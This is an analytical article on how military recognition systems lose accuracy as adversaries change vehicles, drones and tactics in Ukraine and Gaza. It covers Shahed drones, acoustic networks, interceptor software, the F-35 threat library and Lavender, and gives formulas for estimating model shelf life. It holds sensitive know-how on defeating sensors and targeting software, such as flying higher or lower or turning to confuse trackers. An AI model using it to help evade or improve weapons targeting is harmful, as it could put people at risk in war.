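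The scores probably understate how often the detectors found a vehicle at all. Liezenga and colleagues point out that some boxes scored badly because they left out a tank's barrel, which the human labellers had included. A user may not care about the barrel as long as the box contains the rest of the tank. They still conclude that developers need military training data, even for this coarse task.

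The team's preparation of VisDrone also shows how easily a broad vehicle class can leave out a new type of vehicle. The detectors' original training included motorcycles, which the team counted as vehicles. For the extra training, the team kept VisDrone's labels for cars, vans, trucks and buses but dropped those for bicycles, motorcycles and three-wheelers. If the two-wheelers stayed in the pictures without labels, the detectors learned to treat them as background. The extra training may therefore have made the detectors worse at finding motorcycles, even as it helped them find other vehicles from the air. The listed test vehicles included no motorcycles, so the scores wouldn't reflect such a loss.

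Ground robots are harder to recognize with a coarse "vehicle" class. A small tracked robot looks little like the cars and trucks in civilian collections, so the model may not label it a vehicle. Neither the civilian classes nor the listed test vehicles included such a robot.

The main drawback of a coarse class is that it doesn't separate military from civilian vehicles. On the invented road with 100 military vehicles among 1,000, a model that flags 90 percent of all vehicles raises 900 alarms, and 90 of them are on military vehicles. Its precision for military targets is 10 percent, the same as their share of the traffic, so a flagged vehicle is no more likely to be military than any other vehicle on the road. Liezenga and colleagues accept this limitation for their comparison and note that a human operator would have to judge the threat from each vehicle.

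ZIR, the Ukrainian drone kit, has separate classes for cars, minivans, trucks and armoured vehicles. An operator can therefore search for every minivan on a stretch of road near the front and ignore those farther back. The model still can't distinguish the army's minivans from others.

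## Changed movement and tactics

A model that can't distinguish an army's minivan from a civilian one by appearance may still be able to do so by behaviour, for example if the van drives to the same wood every night without headlights. But behaviour is easier to change than appearance, because a driver can take a different road the next day without painting or welding anything.

### How models come to depend on behaviour

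The way vehicles move can affect detection even in a single image, because a detector's features draw on the ground around an object as well as on the object itself. In footage of an advancing column, that ground usually includes a road and other vehicles at regular distances. A blurred shape between two clear tanks is very probably a third tank, so a model trained on such footage learns to use the neighbouring vehicles as evidence. It then gives the same tank, equally blurred, a lower score when the tank is alone under a tree.

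Other software works with tracks, which link the detections of one object over time. A simple tracker assumes that the object keeps its speed and direction. From a position x and a velocity v, it expects the next detection, after a time Δt, at

x + vΔt,

and accepts only detections near that point. A classifier can then use the track's speed, stops and turns, which helps when the object is too small to show any shape. If the object starts to accelerate sideways at a rate a, it ends up ½a(Δt)² away from the expected point. For a drone that turns at 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity, the error is 2.5 m after one second and 10 m after two.

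"Pattern of life" is the intelligence term for the habits of a person or place, such as who visits a house or how often somebody changes phones. A model can score these habits by how closely they resemble those of known militants, or by how far they depart from what is normal in the area. Both methods rely on records of past behavior. In a war, a whole population may change its habits within weeks, which makes those records out of date for militants and everyone else.

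### From columns to a few soldiers on foot

The behaviour of Russian ground forces made them easiest to recognise in the first weeks of the invasion. At the end of February 2022, satellite pictures showed a column about 60 km long on the roads north of Kyiv. The first Avengers models relied on such traffic passing fixed road cameras, and became much less useful when the traffic stopped.

Drones later made any large movement near the front dangerous. Russian assault groups shrank, and some of them switched to motorcycles. By the summer of 2025, groups of two to four soldiers were walking through gaps between Ukrainian positions, hiding in cellars and tree lines and gathering behind the front. In August, such groups got roughly 10 km past the Ukrainian line near Dobropillia. In November, more of them entered Pokrovsk in fog that grounded many Ukrainian drones. Earlier, in March 2025, Russian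 soldiers had stayed out of sight by crawling through an empty gas pipeline to reach Sudzha, a Russian town that Ukraine then held.

| Cue | Column, early 2022 | Infiltrating group, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | Hundreds of metres or more | A few people, sometimes far apart |
| Place | Roads | Tree lines, ruins, cellars |
| Heat | Engines, exhaust and warm tracks | Bodies, sometimes under thermal cloaks |
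| Motion | Steady speed in one direction | Walking, with stops of hours or days |

The change in tactics is well documented, but its effect on recognition models is inferred, since there seems to be no published test comparing a model's recall on columns with its recall on infiltrating groups.

Simple geometry suggests the effect is large. With the camera assumed for the striped trucks, each pixel covers about 0.6 m at a distance of 1 km. Ten tanks at intervals of 50 m make a line more than 700 pixels long. A soldier seen from above is about half a metre wide and fills less than one pixel. A zoom lens makes the soldier larger in the image but narrows the view, so somebody has to know roughly where to point it. Columns followed roads, so operators knew roughly where to look for them.

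Some models can already detect soldiers on foot. ZIR searches for infantry, and general-purpose detectors have always had a "person" class. But a person is small, and none of the detectors that Liezenga and colleagues tested reached 10 mAP on small objects seen from the air. Lowering the confidence threshold would catch more infiltrators, but also more deer, dogs, remaining civilians and friendly soldiers. Long stops also cause problems for software that uses tracks. When a soldier leaves a cellar after six hours, the software starts a new track, which doesn't show that he came from the Russian side.

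Fog removes contrast. If C₀ is the contrast of a target close up, the contrast at a distance R is approximately

C = C₀ × exp(−3.9R / V),

where V is the visibility. With a visibility of 500 m, a target 300 m away keeps about a tenth of its contrast. A freshly trained model would struggle with such a picture too, so this part of the loss isn't drift.

Weather can make drift harder to correct. Drones fly mostly in good weather, so training sets contain far fewer images of soldiers in fog than in clear air. If the enemy moves mainly when drones can't fly, developers will have little footage of the new behaviour for retraining.

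### Shahed drones that kept changing

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian attack drone about 3.5 m long, with a delta wing and a propeller at the back. It appeared in Ukraine in September 2022, and Russia now builds its own version, the Geran-2. Russian engineers have altered it so often that it has the best-dated series of changes of any target in this war. The table's dates for changes to paint, engines and airframes come from CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*.

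| When | Change | Cue affected |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Black paint, on some drones only underneath | Colour |
| January 2024 | First jet-powered version, built in Iran | Sound, speed, heat |
| By July 2024 | Muffled or altered noise | Sound |
| By June 2025 | Flight above 2,000 m | Loudness on the ground, apparent size |
| Later in 2025 | Return to low flight | Background |
| By March 2026 | Turns every few minutes | Motion |
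| 2026 | Two new airframes, the Geran-4 and Geran-5 | Shape |

Most of these changes had a purpose other than defeating a trained model. In *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences*, a 2025 RUSI commentary, Jack Watling writes that Russia sent the drones up to 13,000 feet (4 km) to get above the range of truck-mounted machine guns. Ukrainian Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat puts the effective height of those guns at 1 km, RBC-Ukraine reports. Jet engines help the drone outrun interceptors.

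The black paint was meant to make the drones harder for people to see at night. UNN quotes Ihnat's guess that Russia would use light drones by day and dark ones after sunset. *Russia upgrades Shahed UAVs with carbon* (Petrenko, 2023) reports that he also said the drones had a new radar-absorbing carbon material. The carbon may not have been as new as he suggested, because CSIS lists carbon fibre in the airframe of the first Geran model. Espreso's *Russia starts painting drones black to complicate detection* reports that Ukraine destroyed 74 of 75 drones on the night of 25 November 2023. The paint therefore did not defeat the defences as a whole, but we can't tell from this figure how many of the drones were black or whether crews needed longer to find them.

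Interception rates are a poor measure of recognition. CSIS reports that the monthly rate for Gerans rose from 77 percent in February 2024 to 97 percent in May, and cites an apparent Russian technical report that attributes the rise to a badly designed navigation antenna. If a faulty antenna can change the rate by 20 points, a modest loss of accuracy in a recognition model could easily go unnoticed.

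The drones' routes changed as well. In The Kyiv Independent's *How Russia's Shahed drones are getting more deadly*, from spring 2025, the commander of a mobile gun team near Kyiv recalls that the drones used to follow a planned route, often along the Dnipro river or the Odesa highway, and were easy to destroy. By then some had left those routes and begun manoeuvring when a searchlight found them. He thought operators were steering a few of them live around gun teams they had filmed earlier. A model trained on the old flight paths would have placed the guns wrongly, but the defenders in this account based their expectations on experience, not on a trained model.

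### What happened to acoustic detection

Ukraine's microphone networks are a more direct test because they use trained models and Russia changed the sounds they detect. AlgorithmWatch's *From cloning actors’ voices to detecting missiles* describes how the makers of one network, Zvook, trained their model in 2022 on sounds from the internet and on recordings of aircraft and missiles made with the military's help. They kept adding more data. Sky Fortress, a separate and much larger network, has about 14,000 sensors.

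A propeller with B blades produces a tone at a frequency of

f = B × (revolutions per minute) / 60.

A Shahed's two-bladed propeller turning at 6,000 revolutions per minute produces a 200 Hz tone, along with weaker tones at multiples of that frequency. At 50 m/s, the Doppler effect raises the tone to 200 / (1 − 50/343) = 234 Hz as the drone approaches and lowers it to about 175 Hz as it flies away. A model therefore has to recognize an unmodified Shahed across a fairly wide range of pitches, which should also help it recognize one with a slightly different engine. A muffler mostly reduces volume, but a jet engine is a bigger change because it removes the propeller's tones.

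The only published figure for the damage comes from UNITED24 Media's *Sky Fortress* (2025), which reports that Russian attempts to alter the drones' noise lowered the system's accuracy by just 3 percent. The article doesn't identify who measured this, and "accuracy" could mean recall, precision or something else. It is also unclear whether the figure describes the system before or after retraining. The article's main source on the network is an anonymous engineer who works on it.

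Earlier praise has a similar weakness. Charter 97's *The Economist*, a repost of that magazine's article of July 2024, says that Russian units muffle their drones and that the detection algorithms "promptly adapt". This account appears to come from Riki Ellison, a missile-defence advocate whose organisation arranged demonstrations of Sky Fortress for NATO countries. *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (January 2026), from NSATU, the NATO command that coordinates support for Ukraine, still recommended more sensors and mentioned no loss of performance from changed drone noise. It is weak confirmation, because it is a short, AI-assisted digest of press articles, including the one in UNITED24 Media.

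Even so, continued investment is weak evidence that the networks still worked. UNITED24 Media reports that NATO had agreed to fund 15,000 newer sensors and that the networks tracked 20 percent of incoming targets by sound alone.

Flying higher may have hurt acoustic detection more than mufflers did. A drone at 3 km has the same acoustic signature as one at 500 m, but its sound is about 16 decibels weaker when it reaches the ground directly below, not counting absorption by the air. According to Charter 97's repost, Zvook could detect drones up to 5 km away. If that range applies in every direction, a sensor covers a circle of radius √(5² − h²) km against drones at a height of h km. At 4 km the radius is 3 km, and the sensor covers about 36 percent of the area it covers near the ground. FENEK, another Ukrainian system, detects a Shahed at about 3 km, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s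 FENEK acoustic system now detects cruise missiles*. If that range also applies in every direction, FENEK would miss a Shahed flying at 4 km.

The reports agree that Shahed drones are flying higher, but differ on the altitude. *Russian Shahed loitering munitions fight escalating 'sword and shield' battle* cites a speaker at a June 2025 conference who put the altitude above 2,000 m, while Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps reports crossings at 2 to 3 km. US General James Hecker considered acoustic detection workable up to about 3 km. None of these accounts gives the share of high-flying drones that the microphones missed. Any such misses would result from the microphones' limited range, so retraining the recognition model would do little to reduce them.

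A faster drone also travels farther before an alert reaches the army, even if the model recognizes it correctly. Sound from 5 km away takes almost 15 seconds to arrive, and Zvook's alerts took up to 12 seconds more to appear on the army's map. In those 27 seconds, a drone flying at 200 km/h covers 1.5 km. The jet-powered Geran-3, which CSIS says can reach 300 mph (480 km/h), would cover about 3.6 km.

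A change in a drone's sound also doesn't reliably show what changed in the drone. After a strike on Odesa one April night, several usually reliable social media accounts reported jet-powered drones because the final dive sounded louder and higher-pitched than before. EurAsian Times' *All Bark & No Bite* points out that nobody had found wreckage of a jet-powered drone. An acoustic model with separate classes for propeller and jet drones could make the same mistake.

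### Interceptors with image recognition

Ukraine increasingly attacks Shaheds with small interceptor drones, some of which use software to recognise their target. Octopus, a British-Ukrainian design, steers itself by image recognition in the last phase. Merops comes from a company founded by the former Google head Eric Schmidt. A pilot flies it to within sight of the Shahed, and the software then carries out the attack without the pilot.

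*Automated shootdown* (2026), an article from The Economist, describes two Russian responses to the Merops interceptor. Merops attacked from below, where the Shahed stood out against the sky, so the Shaheds began to fly lower. Later they manoeuvred every couple of minutes "to trick algorithms". DroneXL's *Ukraine Is Scaling Up Interceptor Drones* (2026) repeats both claims from the same reporting, without independent confirmation.

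The first response, flying low, changes the background behind the target. A Shahed seen from below is a dark shape against a fairly even sky. When it flies near the ground, an interceptor's camera often shows it against fields, roofs or trees, and the training data of a model trained mostly on views against the sky would have included few such images. Watling confirms that background clutter makes low-level interception harder. He also mentions poor connections between the supporting radars, so not every failure at low level is due to image recognition.

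Turning could help a Shahed evade an interceptor even if the recognition model identifies it correctly. The interceptor may aim at the wrong point, because a target that starts to turn leaves its predicted path within a second or two. It may also be too fast to follow a tight turn. Recognition suffers only if the banking drone shows an outline that the model wasn't trained to recognize. The crew quoted in *How Ukraine’s air defence warriors take aim at Putin’s drone swarms* describes Shaheds that dodge just before impact, which sounds more like an attempt to outmaneuver the interceptor than to avoid recognition.

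If the stated purpose is right, the regular turns are deception aimed at software, though perhaps at a tracker rather than a classifier. The evidence for that purpose is what Ukrainian commanders told a journalist. No one has published hit rates from before and after either change. DroneXL reports a 95 percent hit rate for Merops but doesn't give dates or the number of attempts.

Ukraine's overall interception figures show no collapse. According to The Economist, Ukraine shot down a record 1,704 Shaheds in January 2026, half of those launched, and interceptor drones made about 70 percent of the kills. CEPA's *Ukraine’s Air Defenses* reports that Ukraine claimed to have destroyed or suppressed 80.2 percent of all Russian aerial targets in December and 89.9 percent in March. Ukraine was adding interceptors throughout this period, so a recognition model could have got worse while the overall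 rate rose.

The new airframes would be harder for a recognition model to handle than new paint is. The Geran-4 keeps a version of the delta wing, but the Geran-5 looks more like a cruise missile and would be a new class for a model trained only on delta wings. Russia also attaches objects to the older drones, including an air-to-air missile and, in March 2026, two small attack drones on top of one airframe. There are no public tests of interceptor software on any of these. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports a successful combat trial in which the interceptor's software recognised a Shahed as it approached, but that single success doesn't show how well the software would recognise other shapes. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, stressed to Odessa Journal the difficulty posed by the jet-powered drones' speed, not their appearance.

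### The F-35 and its threat library

Military aircraft recognised radars by their signals long before drones carried neural networks. The aircraft measures properties such as a signal's frequency and the interval between pulses, then compares them with a list of known radars, called a threat library. In early 2022 this method temporarily failed to recognise one of the world's best-known air-defence systems.

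Twelve F-35s from the US Air Force's 388th Fighter Wing arrived in Germany eight days before Russia invaded Ukraine. They collected signals from air-defence radars in Ukraine and Kaliningrad without crossing the border. Colonel Craig Andrle of the wing said the jet didn't identify an SA-20, a version of the Russian S-300 missile system, although he knew what it was and intelligence reports confirmed it. He said the system was operating "potentially, in a war reserve mode that we haven't seen before". The original account is his interview with Air Force Times on 20 March 2023, which appears in Defense News' *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023).

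A "war reserve" mode is a way of operating that an army doesn't use in peacetime, so that nobody can record it. Andrle observed that the identification failed and suggested such a mode as the explanation, but his word "potentially" shows that he wasn't certain. He didn't mention frequencies, although EurAsian Times' *Unusual Failure!* says the jets unexpectedly encountered unknown ones. A weak signal or an incomplete library entry could also have caused the failure.

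A threat library isn't a learned model, since engineers write its entries from recorded signals and nobody trains it on labelled examples. It still goes stale for the same reason, which is that its contents describe the past. A simple version of the comparison, with invented numbers, shows how. For each measured property x, the library holds a usual value m and a usual spread s, and the software computes

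d² = sum of ((x − m) / s)² over all properties.

The software accepts the entry with the smallest d if d is below a limit, say 3. If a radar's entry gives a pulse interval of 500 microseconds with a spread of 5, a new mode with an interval of 350 microseconds is 30 spreads away. The software then rejects the match even if every other property fits perfectly.

The rejection was useful because an ordinary image classifier would have had to pick one of its existing classes. The F-35 instead flagged the object, and personnel updated the data and loaded them back into the jet. After that, NATO aircraft could identify and locate the system. An engineer can often correct a library by adding one entry, whereas retraining a network on a new class can lower its recall on the old ones. Both fixes depend on somebody noticing the failure. In this case, Andrle already knew from other intelligence what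 the jet had detected.

### Lavender and the habits of people in Gaza

Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza raises the same problem for models that score people. In *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine, Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023.

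According to the sources, as summarised by Fortune (2024), the system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from photographs, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. The training data also included some civil defence workers, so part of what the model learned about militants came from people who were not fighters.

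Abraham also cites a 2021 book, *The Human-Machine Team*, whose author he identified as the commander of Israel's intelligence unit 8200. The book describes a similar system and gives examples of suspicious features, including changing phones every few months and moving house often. It doesn't establish that Lavender used these features. If Lavender did use them, the war would quickly have made them less useful, because bombing and evacuation orders made most people in Gaza move, and many of them lost or shared phones.

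Suppose that before a war, 30 percent of militants and 3 percent of other people had recently moved house. A recent move then multiplied the odds that someone was a militant by 10. If militants made up 2 percent of the population, a person who had moved had a 17 percent probability of being one. During the war, 95 percent of militants and 90 percent of everyone else move. The correct multiplier falls to 1.06, and the probability for a person who has moved falls to 2.1 percent. A model that keeps its prewar weights still multiplies by 10, so it assigns a probability of 17 percent to about 90 percent of the population.

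Here, P(y|x), the probability of label y given observed behavior x, has changed. More training examples of displaced people with the old labels wouldn't help, because the same habit now means something different.

A second kind of error comes from using phones and homes to link data to a person. If a militant's phone passes to a cousin, the cousin comes under suspicion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) mentions this among the errors that +972 Magazine reported. One of Abraham's sources said that people in Gaza changed phones all the time during the war and that no automatic method could reliably tell whose number was whose. Human Rights Watch, in *Gaza*, adds that phone location data are not accurate enough for military decisions, especially with Gaza's communications network so badly damaged.

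According to +972 Magazine, the reported error rate of 10 percent came from a manual check of several hundred names early in the war, after which the army approved wide use of the system. If the rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 had no militant affiliation. Because the check was done only once, early on, it can't show whether the error rate grew as more people moved. Officers described human reviews as short as 20 seconds, which suggests that reviewers would have caught few new errors.

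The Israeli military rejects the central claim, saying that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and that Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", as quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. It also says that such data are only advisory and that people make the targeting decisions. However, London Review of Books' *Kill Lists* reports that its author's own sources confirmed that Lavender and two related systems were in wide use.

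The dispute over whether Lavender is AI has limited bearing on staleness, because a targeting system can become outdated even if it uses no machine learning. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) suggests that Gospel, the related system for buildings, may collect reports about a militant and point an analyst to the place that recurs in them, often the family home. If the family has fled and strangers are sheltering in the house, such a system would still point to it because the old reports do.

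The interviews are evidence of how officers used Lavender, and the displacement of Gaza's population is beyond dispute. It is plausible that the displacement made Lavender's scores less accurate, but this is an inference. Testing it would require scores from before and after people moved, and reliable knowledge of who was a militant.

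## How long a recognition model lasts

Russian vehicles, drones and tactics have changed so often since 2022 that a recognition model could plausibly become outdated within months. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) warns that models trained on static data sets "risk rapid obsolescence" but doesn't say how long they last. She was director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which studies satellite and aerial imagery.

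The Avengers' first models lost much of their use about six weeks after the invasion began, because the traffic stopped passing the roadside cameras. They therefore provide little evidence of how long a model lasts when it still has targets in view.

A model's shelf life runs from the end of data collection until the model goes stale, meaning it no longer performs as well as its users require. The same model can be stale for a weapon that needs a recall of 0.95 and still be useful to an analyst who needs only 0.70.

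### Testing a model on later months

A time-split test measures a model's shelf life directly. A developer trains the model on footage recorded up to a certain date, leaves it unchanged and tests it on footage from each later month. A random split is easier but hides drift, because it puts footage from every month in both the training and test sets.

Falling scores alone don't prove drift, since the later footage may simply be harder. The developer therefore needs a second, fresh model, trained on recent footage and tested on the same pictures as the old one. For any month,

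loss from drift = recall of the fresh model − recall of the old model.

Suppose the old model's recall falls from 0.85 in March to 0.60 in November. If a newly trained model reaches only 0.65 in November, drift accounts for 5 points of the drop and the other 20 probably come from fog, distance or poor cameras. If the new model reaches 0.84, drift accounts for nearly all of the drop.

Several mistakes can spoil such a test. Successive frames of a video are almost identical, so the developer has to keep each video entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The developer also needs the date each clip was recorded, which may be months before it was posted. The training footage should cover a full year, so that the developer doesn't mistake winter snow for a lasting change in the enemy's equipment.

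Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on battlefield imagery. Ukraine's defence ministry could probably run one, since it holds millions of labelled frames from combat flights and presumably knows when its drones recorded them.

Time-split tests are better established in research on malware, where criminals keep rewriting their programs to escape detection. *TESSERACT* (2024) provides code for measuring how a classifier's performance decays over a chosen period, such as three months. Its experiments showed that classifiers may perform unevenly over time even with retraining.

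*Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) compares three training schedules for malware classifiers. Classifiers retrained at every interval did much better on average than those trained only once. Retraining only after a statistical check detected a change worked about as well as retraining every time. If this also held for imagery, developers could skip much of the labelling in months when the check detected no change.

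Tests of retrained models can exaggerate the benefit of retraining. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), each retrained model was tested on samples from the same batch as its training data. This shows how well a model could perform if retraining took no time. An army always uses its models on footage recorded after the training data, so it should expect a smaller gain.

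In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) trained language models on Ukrainian court decisions from 2008–2013, 2014–2021 or 2022–2026 and tested each model on all three periods. Performance fell by about 20 percentage points when models were tested on periods later than their training data, and extra training on Swiss cases hardly changed this. The same design would suit drone footage, but it would need shorter periods to distinguish a model that lasts six months from one that lasts three years.

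The closest civilian study of overhead pictures used a camera high above a New York intersection. *Constellation Dataset* (Turkcan, Zang and colleagues, 2024) compared detectors trained on pictures from 2019 and 2020 with detectors trained on pictures from 2023. Performance drifted as conditions at the intersection changed, even though the camera covered the same place throughout and nobody was trying to hide from it. The city also repaved the street, which changed the background.

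Weather can distort a comparison between years. In the New York data, all 600 pictures from a rare day of wildfire smoke are in the test set, so a comparison that included them would mix the effect of smoke with the effect of time. The study also can't show when performance began to fall, because it covers only two periods, about three years apart.

### Three videos from Ukraine

The nearest public result on battlefield footage comes from TNO, which also ran the occlusion and camouflage experiments. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) cut 289 pictures of vehicles out of three public videos from Ukraine. They labelled each vehicle by its function, such as military truck or self-propelled artillery, and had a CLIP model classify the pictures. It correctly classified 81 percent of the pictures from the first video, 45 percent from the second and 88 percent from the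 third.

These scores don't measure drift. The team numbers the videos but doesn't date them, so the scores can't be placed in chronological order. The model's training cut-off date is also unknown, and Alblas and colleagues acknowledge that its training data may include pictures from these videos. A time-split test requires footage that is known to be newer than the training data.

Alblas and colleagues link the differences to the quality of the videos. This is likely, because the pictures are low-resolution crops and some of the vehicles are partly hidden. The three videos may also show different mixes of vehicles, some of which are harder to classify. Testing a newly trained model on the same crops could have shown how much of the low score came from poor pictures, but the team didn't train one because they were studying another question.

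The second video scored at least 36 points below the others, a gap too large to explain by a few unlucky pictures. If each video supplied about 96 crops and all were independent, chance would move a score of 45 percent by about 10 points in either direction. However, several crops from one video can show the same vehicle, so a single hard-to-recognize truck may have caused a large share of the errors.

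The result shows the risk of running a time-split test with one video per month. Scores like these from three consecutive months would make it look as if the model became outdated in the second month and recovered in the third, when the cause might only be a bad camera. The test needs many videos from each month, taken from different units and places.

### The Lancet-3 and its lock-on failures

Russia's Lancet-3 drone may be a real case of a recognition model that failed within months. Russian forces began using a new version on 21 October 2023, according to an Institute for the Study of War assessment summarised in *Russian forces use new drone that autonomously identifies targets* (Ivashkiv, 2023). The new version reportedly had automatic targeting that could identify different types of target. Videos from operators' screens that autumn often showed a moving box around the target and the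 words "target locked", but both had disappeared from new videos by mid-February 2024.

The journalist David Hambling noticed the change and concluded that the maker had released its recognition software too early and then withdrawn it. Three drone experts interviewed that month for Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* thought this was probable. One of them, Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had not seen independent confirmation and doubted that any could exist. The box might also have vanished because the maker changed the display or somebody edited the videos before posting them.

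Even if Hambling was right, releasing software too early is a different problem from a model becoming obsolete. If drift were the cause, the Lancet would have worked well at first, then got worse on vehicles that had changed while still working on those that had not. The Institute for the Study of War dates the lock-on trouble to late 2023 and early 2024, soon after the new version arrived. There are no published hit rates for the drone's first weeks to compare with later ones, and no public record of when the maker collected the training data.

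The institute also observes that combat footage showed hits on some artillery and rocket launchers but no attacks on camouflaged targets. This could be because the model misses camouflaged vehicles, or because Russia publishes only successful strikes, which tend to be on vehicles that operators can see clearly.

The failures may have been errors in lock-on tracking rather than recognition. A lock-on tracker can switch to a similar object nearby, which seems to be what happened in the strike on a pile of debris. In August 2025, www1.ru (2025) relayed a statement from ZALA, the Lancet's maker, that the operator points to an object and the Lancet then holds the target itself. ZALA called this fully automatic targeting, but the description fits lock-on tracking.

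The software changed again soon after Hambling's article. On 1 March 2024, SOFX's *Russia’s Lancet Drone May Have Autonomous Targeting Capabilities* reported that the display now showed the names of vehicles instead of a general lock message. The maker may have retrained the model, installed a different one or just added a label, but the videos don't show which.

### A formula for shelf life

Without a time-split test, a simple calculation can at least show what would have to be true for a model to go stale within months. Suppose that crews start adding one new structure to their vehicles. A share p of vehicles carries it at time t. The model's recall is R0 on unmodified vehicles and R1 on modified ones. Its overall recall is then

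R(t) = (1 − p)R0 + pR1.

If users require a recall of at least Rmin, the model goes stale when p passes

p\* = (R0 − Rmin) / (R0 − R1).

With invented values of 0.90 for R0, 0.55 for R1 and 0.80 for Rmin, the limit is 0.10 / 0.35 = 0.286. The model is stale once more than 28.6 percent of vehicles carry the structure.

The date depends on how fast crews adopt it. New equipment often spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when few vehicles remain without it. A logistic curve describes this pattern:

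ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + kt,

where p₀ is the share at the start and k sets the speed. If the share rises from 5 to 50 percent in six months, k is ln(19) / 6, or about 0.49 per month. It reaches the limit after

t = (ln(0.4) + ln(19)) / 0.49 = 4.1 months.

A replacement model has to be ready by then. Refresh time covers noticing the change, collecting and labelling examples, retraining, testing and fielding. If the steps after noticing take three months, somebody has to notice the structure within 1.1 months of the start, when about 8 percent of vehicles carry it.

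Each row of the table changes only one input. The last column gives the share of vehicles already modified at the latest moment when someone can notice the change and still replace the model in time. If this share is below 5 percent, that moment comes before the start of the period measured in the example.

| Changed input | Share at the limit | Months to the limit | Latest share for noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
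| None | 28.6% | 4.1 | 8% |
| Recall on unmodified vehicles 0.95 | 37.5% | 5.0 | 12% |
| Recall on unmodified vehicles 0.85 | 16.7% | 2.7 | 4% |
| Recall on modified vehicles 0.70 | 50.0% | 6.0 | 19% |
| Recall on modified vehicles 0.30 | 16.7% | 2.7 | 4% |
| Recall on modified vehicles 0 | 11.1% | 1.8 | 3% |
| Required recall 0.70 | 57.1% | 6.6 | 23% |
| Required recall 0.85 | 14.3% | 2.3 | 4% |
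| Rise from 5% to 50% in 3 months | 28.6% | 2.1 | 2% |
| Rise from 5% to 50% in 12 months | 28.6% | 8.3 | 16% |
| One week from noticing to fielding | 28.6% | 4.1 | 26% |
| Six months from noticing to fielding | 28.6% | 4.1 | 2% |

A model could therefore plausibly last a matter of months, but the result depends on the inputs. The changes in the table, none of them extreme, give times to the limit from under two months to over eight. If crews took two years to go from 5 to 50 percent, the model would last 16.5 months. That pace may be closer to the history of the roof screens, which became a regular accessory about 25 months after the first photographs of them.

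A model may also never become obsolete. If only a fifth of crews ever add the structure, recall settles at 0.83, above the requirement. Recall also stays high enough if the model achieves at least 0.80 on modified vehicles. A model that only separates tanks from trucks is more likely to keep meeting its requirement than one that has to tell a T-72 from a T-90. Pierson notes that analysts often need only the coarse label, while targeting can require the exact type.

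A model also goes stale sooner when several changes spread at once. If no vehicle carries more than one of them, the losses in recall add up. For example, if two structures are each on 15 percent of vehicles, and recall is 0.55 on vehicles with either one, overall recall is 0.795. The model is then stale, even though each structure is well below the limit of 28.6 percent.

Adoption also varies along the front. Suppose that 10 percent of all vehicles have the structure, but one brigade has put it on 80 percent of its vehicles. Average recall is still 0.865, but a drone team facing that brigade gets a recall of only 0.62. The model is already stale for that team, which can't be seen from the average for the whole front.

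The example counts time from when 5 percent of vehicles carry the structure, but shelf life starts when data collection ends. If the training footage ended before any crew had built one, shelf life also includes the months it took to reach 5 percent. A logistic curve can't show how long that took, because it never starts from zero.

None of the inputs is publicly known for a real model and a real structure. The TNO camouflage experiment doesn't give a value for R1, because it measured mAP, not recall. Somebody could estimate p by counting the cages in dated photographs of destroyed vehicles. If cages work, the count would be biased, because caged vehicles would appear less often among the wrecks.

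The formula also leaves out false alarms, so it can't show a loss of precision when the mix of traffic changes.

### Noticing the change

In the main example, recall has fallen only from 0.90 to 0.87 by the time somebody has to notice the new structure. A drop this small is hard to measure. If an analyst checks the model's work on 100 vehicles, the measured recall typically varies by about three points through chance, which is as much as the drop. Checking 1,000 vehicles reduces that variation to about one point.

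An analyst who looks at the same 100 vehicles would see about eight with the new structure, which is hard to overlook. Reviewing footage therefore reveals the change sooner than tracking the model's performance, provided that the analyst sees a representative sample. If the software passes on only the vehicles it has detected, modified ones make up about 5 percent of them instead of 8, because the model misses modified vehicles more often.

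Software can also monitor incoming pictures and warn when they stop resembling the training data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that evaluating such warnings only on accuracy ignores the time needed to reach a decision. Its example is a search-and-rescue drone trained on one set of coastal pictures and used on another. An army would also need a person to find out whether the enemy had changed anything, because the first snow or a new camera would make the pictures unusual too.

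The TNO team that tested the three Ukrainian videos was trying to automate this search for causes. Its software groups test pictures by their surroundings and has GPT-5 mini, a language model, describe what the pictures in each group have in common. A developer could then learn, for example, that most errors come from vehicles under trees. For military vehicles, the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and Alblas and colleagues conclude that the method can't yet replace human inspection. The software also subtracts the average picture of each class to focus on the surroundings, which could make it less sensitive to a cage, since a cage is part of the vehicle.

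### CENTCOM's seven-day goal

The most specific public target for how quickly to update models comes from US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American forces in the Middle East. In a solicitation dated 31 May 2024 for a project named Desert Sentry, CENTCOM and the Pentagon's AI office looked for easier ways to use computer vision. One of the two problems they wanted to solve was how to update models as fast as the threat changes, according to Defense Daily's *CENTCOM, CDAO Want Easier Way To Use Computer Vision*.

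CENTCOM wants analysts and operators with little technical training to be able to produce a custom model in seven days or less, according to two of its officials in DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters*. Michael Foster, the command's chief data officer, said users usually send a request to developers and then "stand by and wait". He called the new models a "gap filler" for urgent needs, to be used alongside the ordinary ones.

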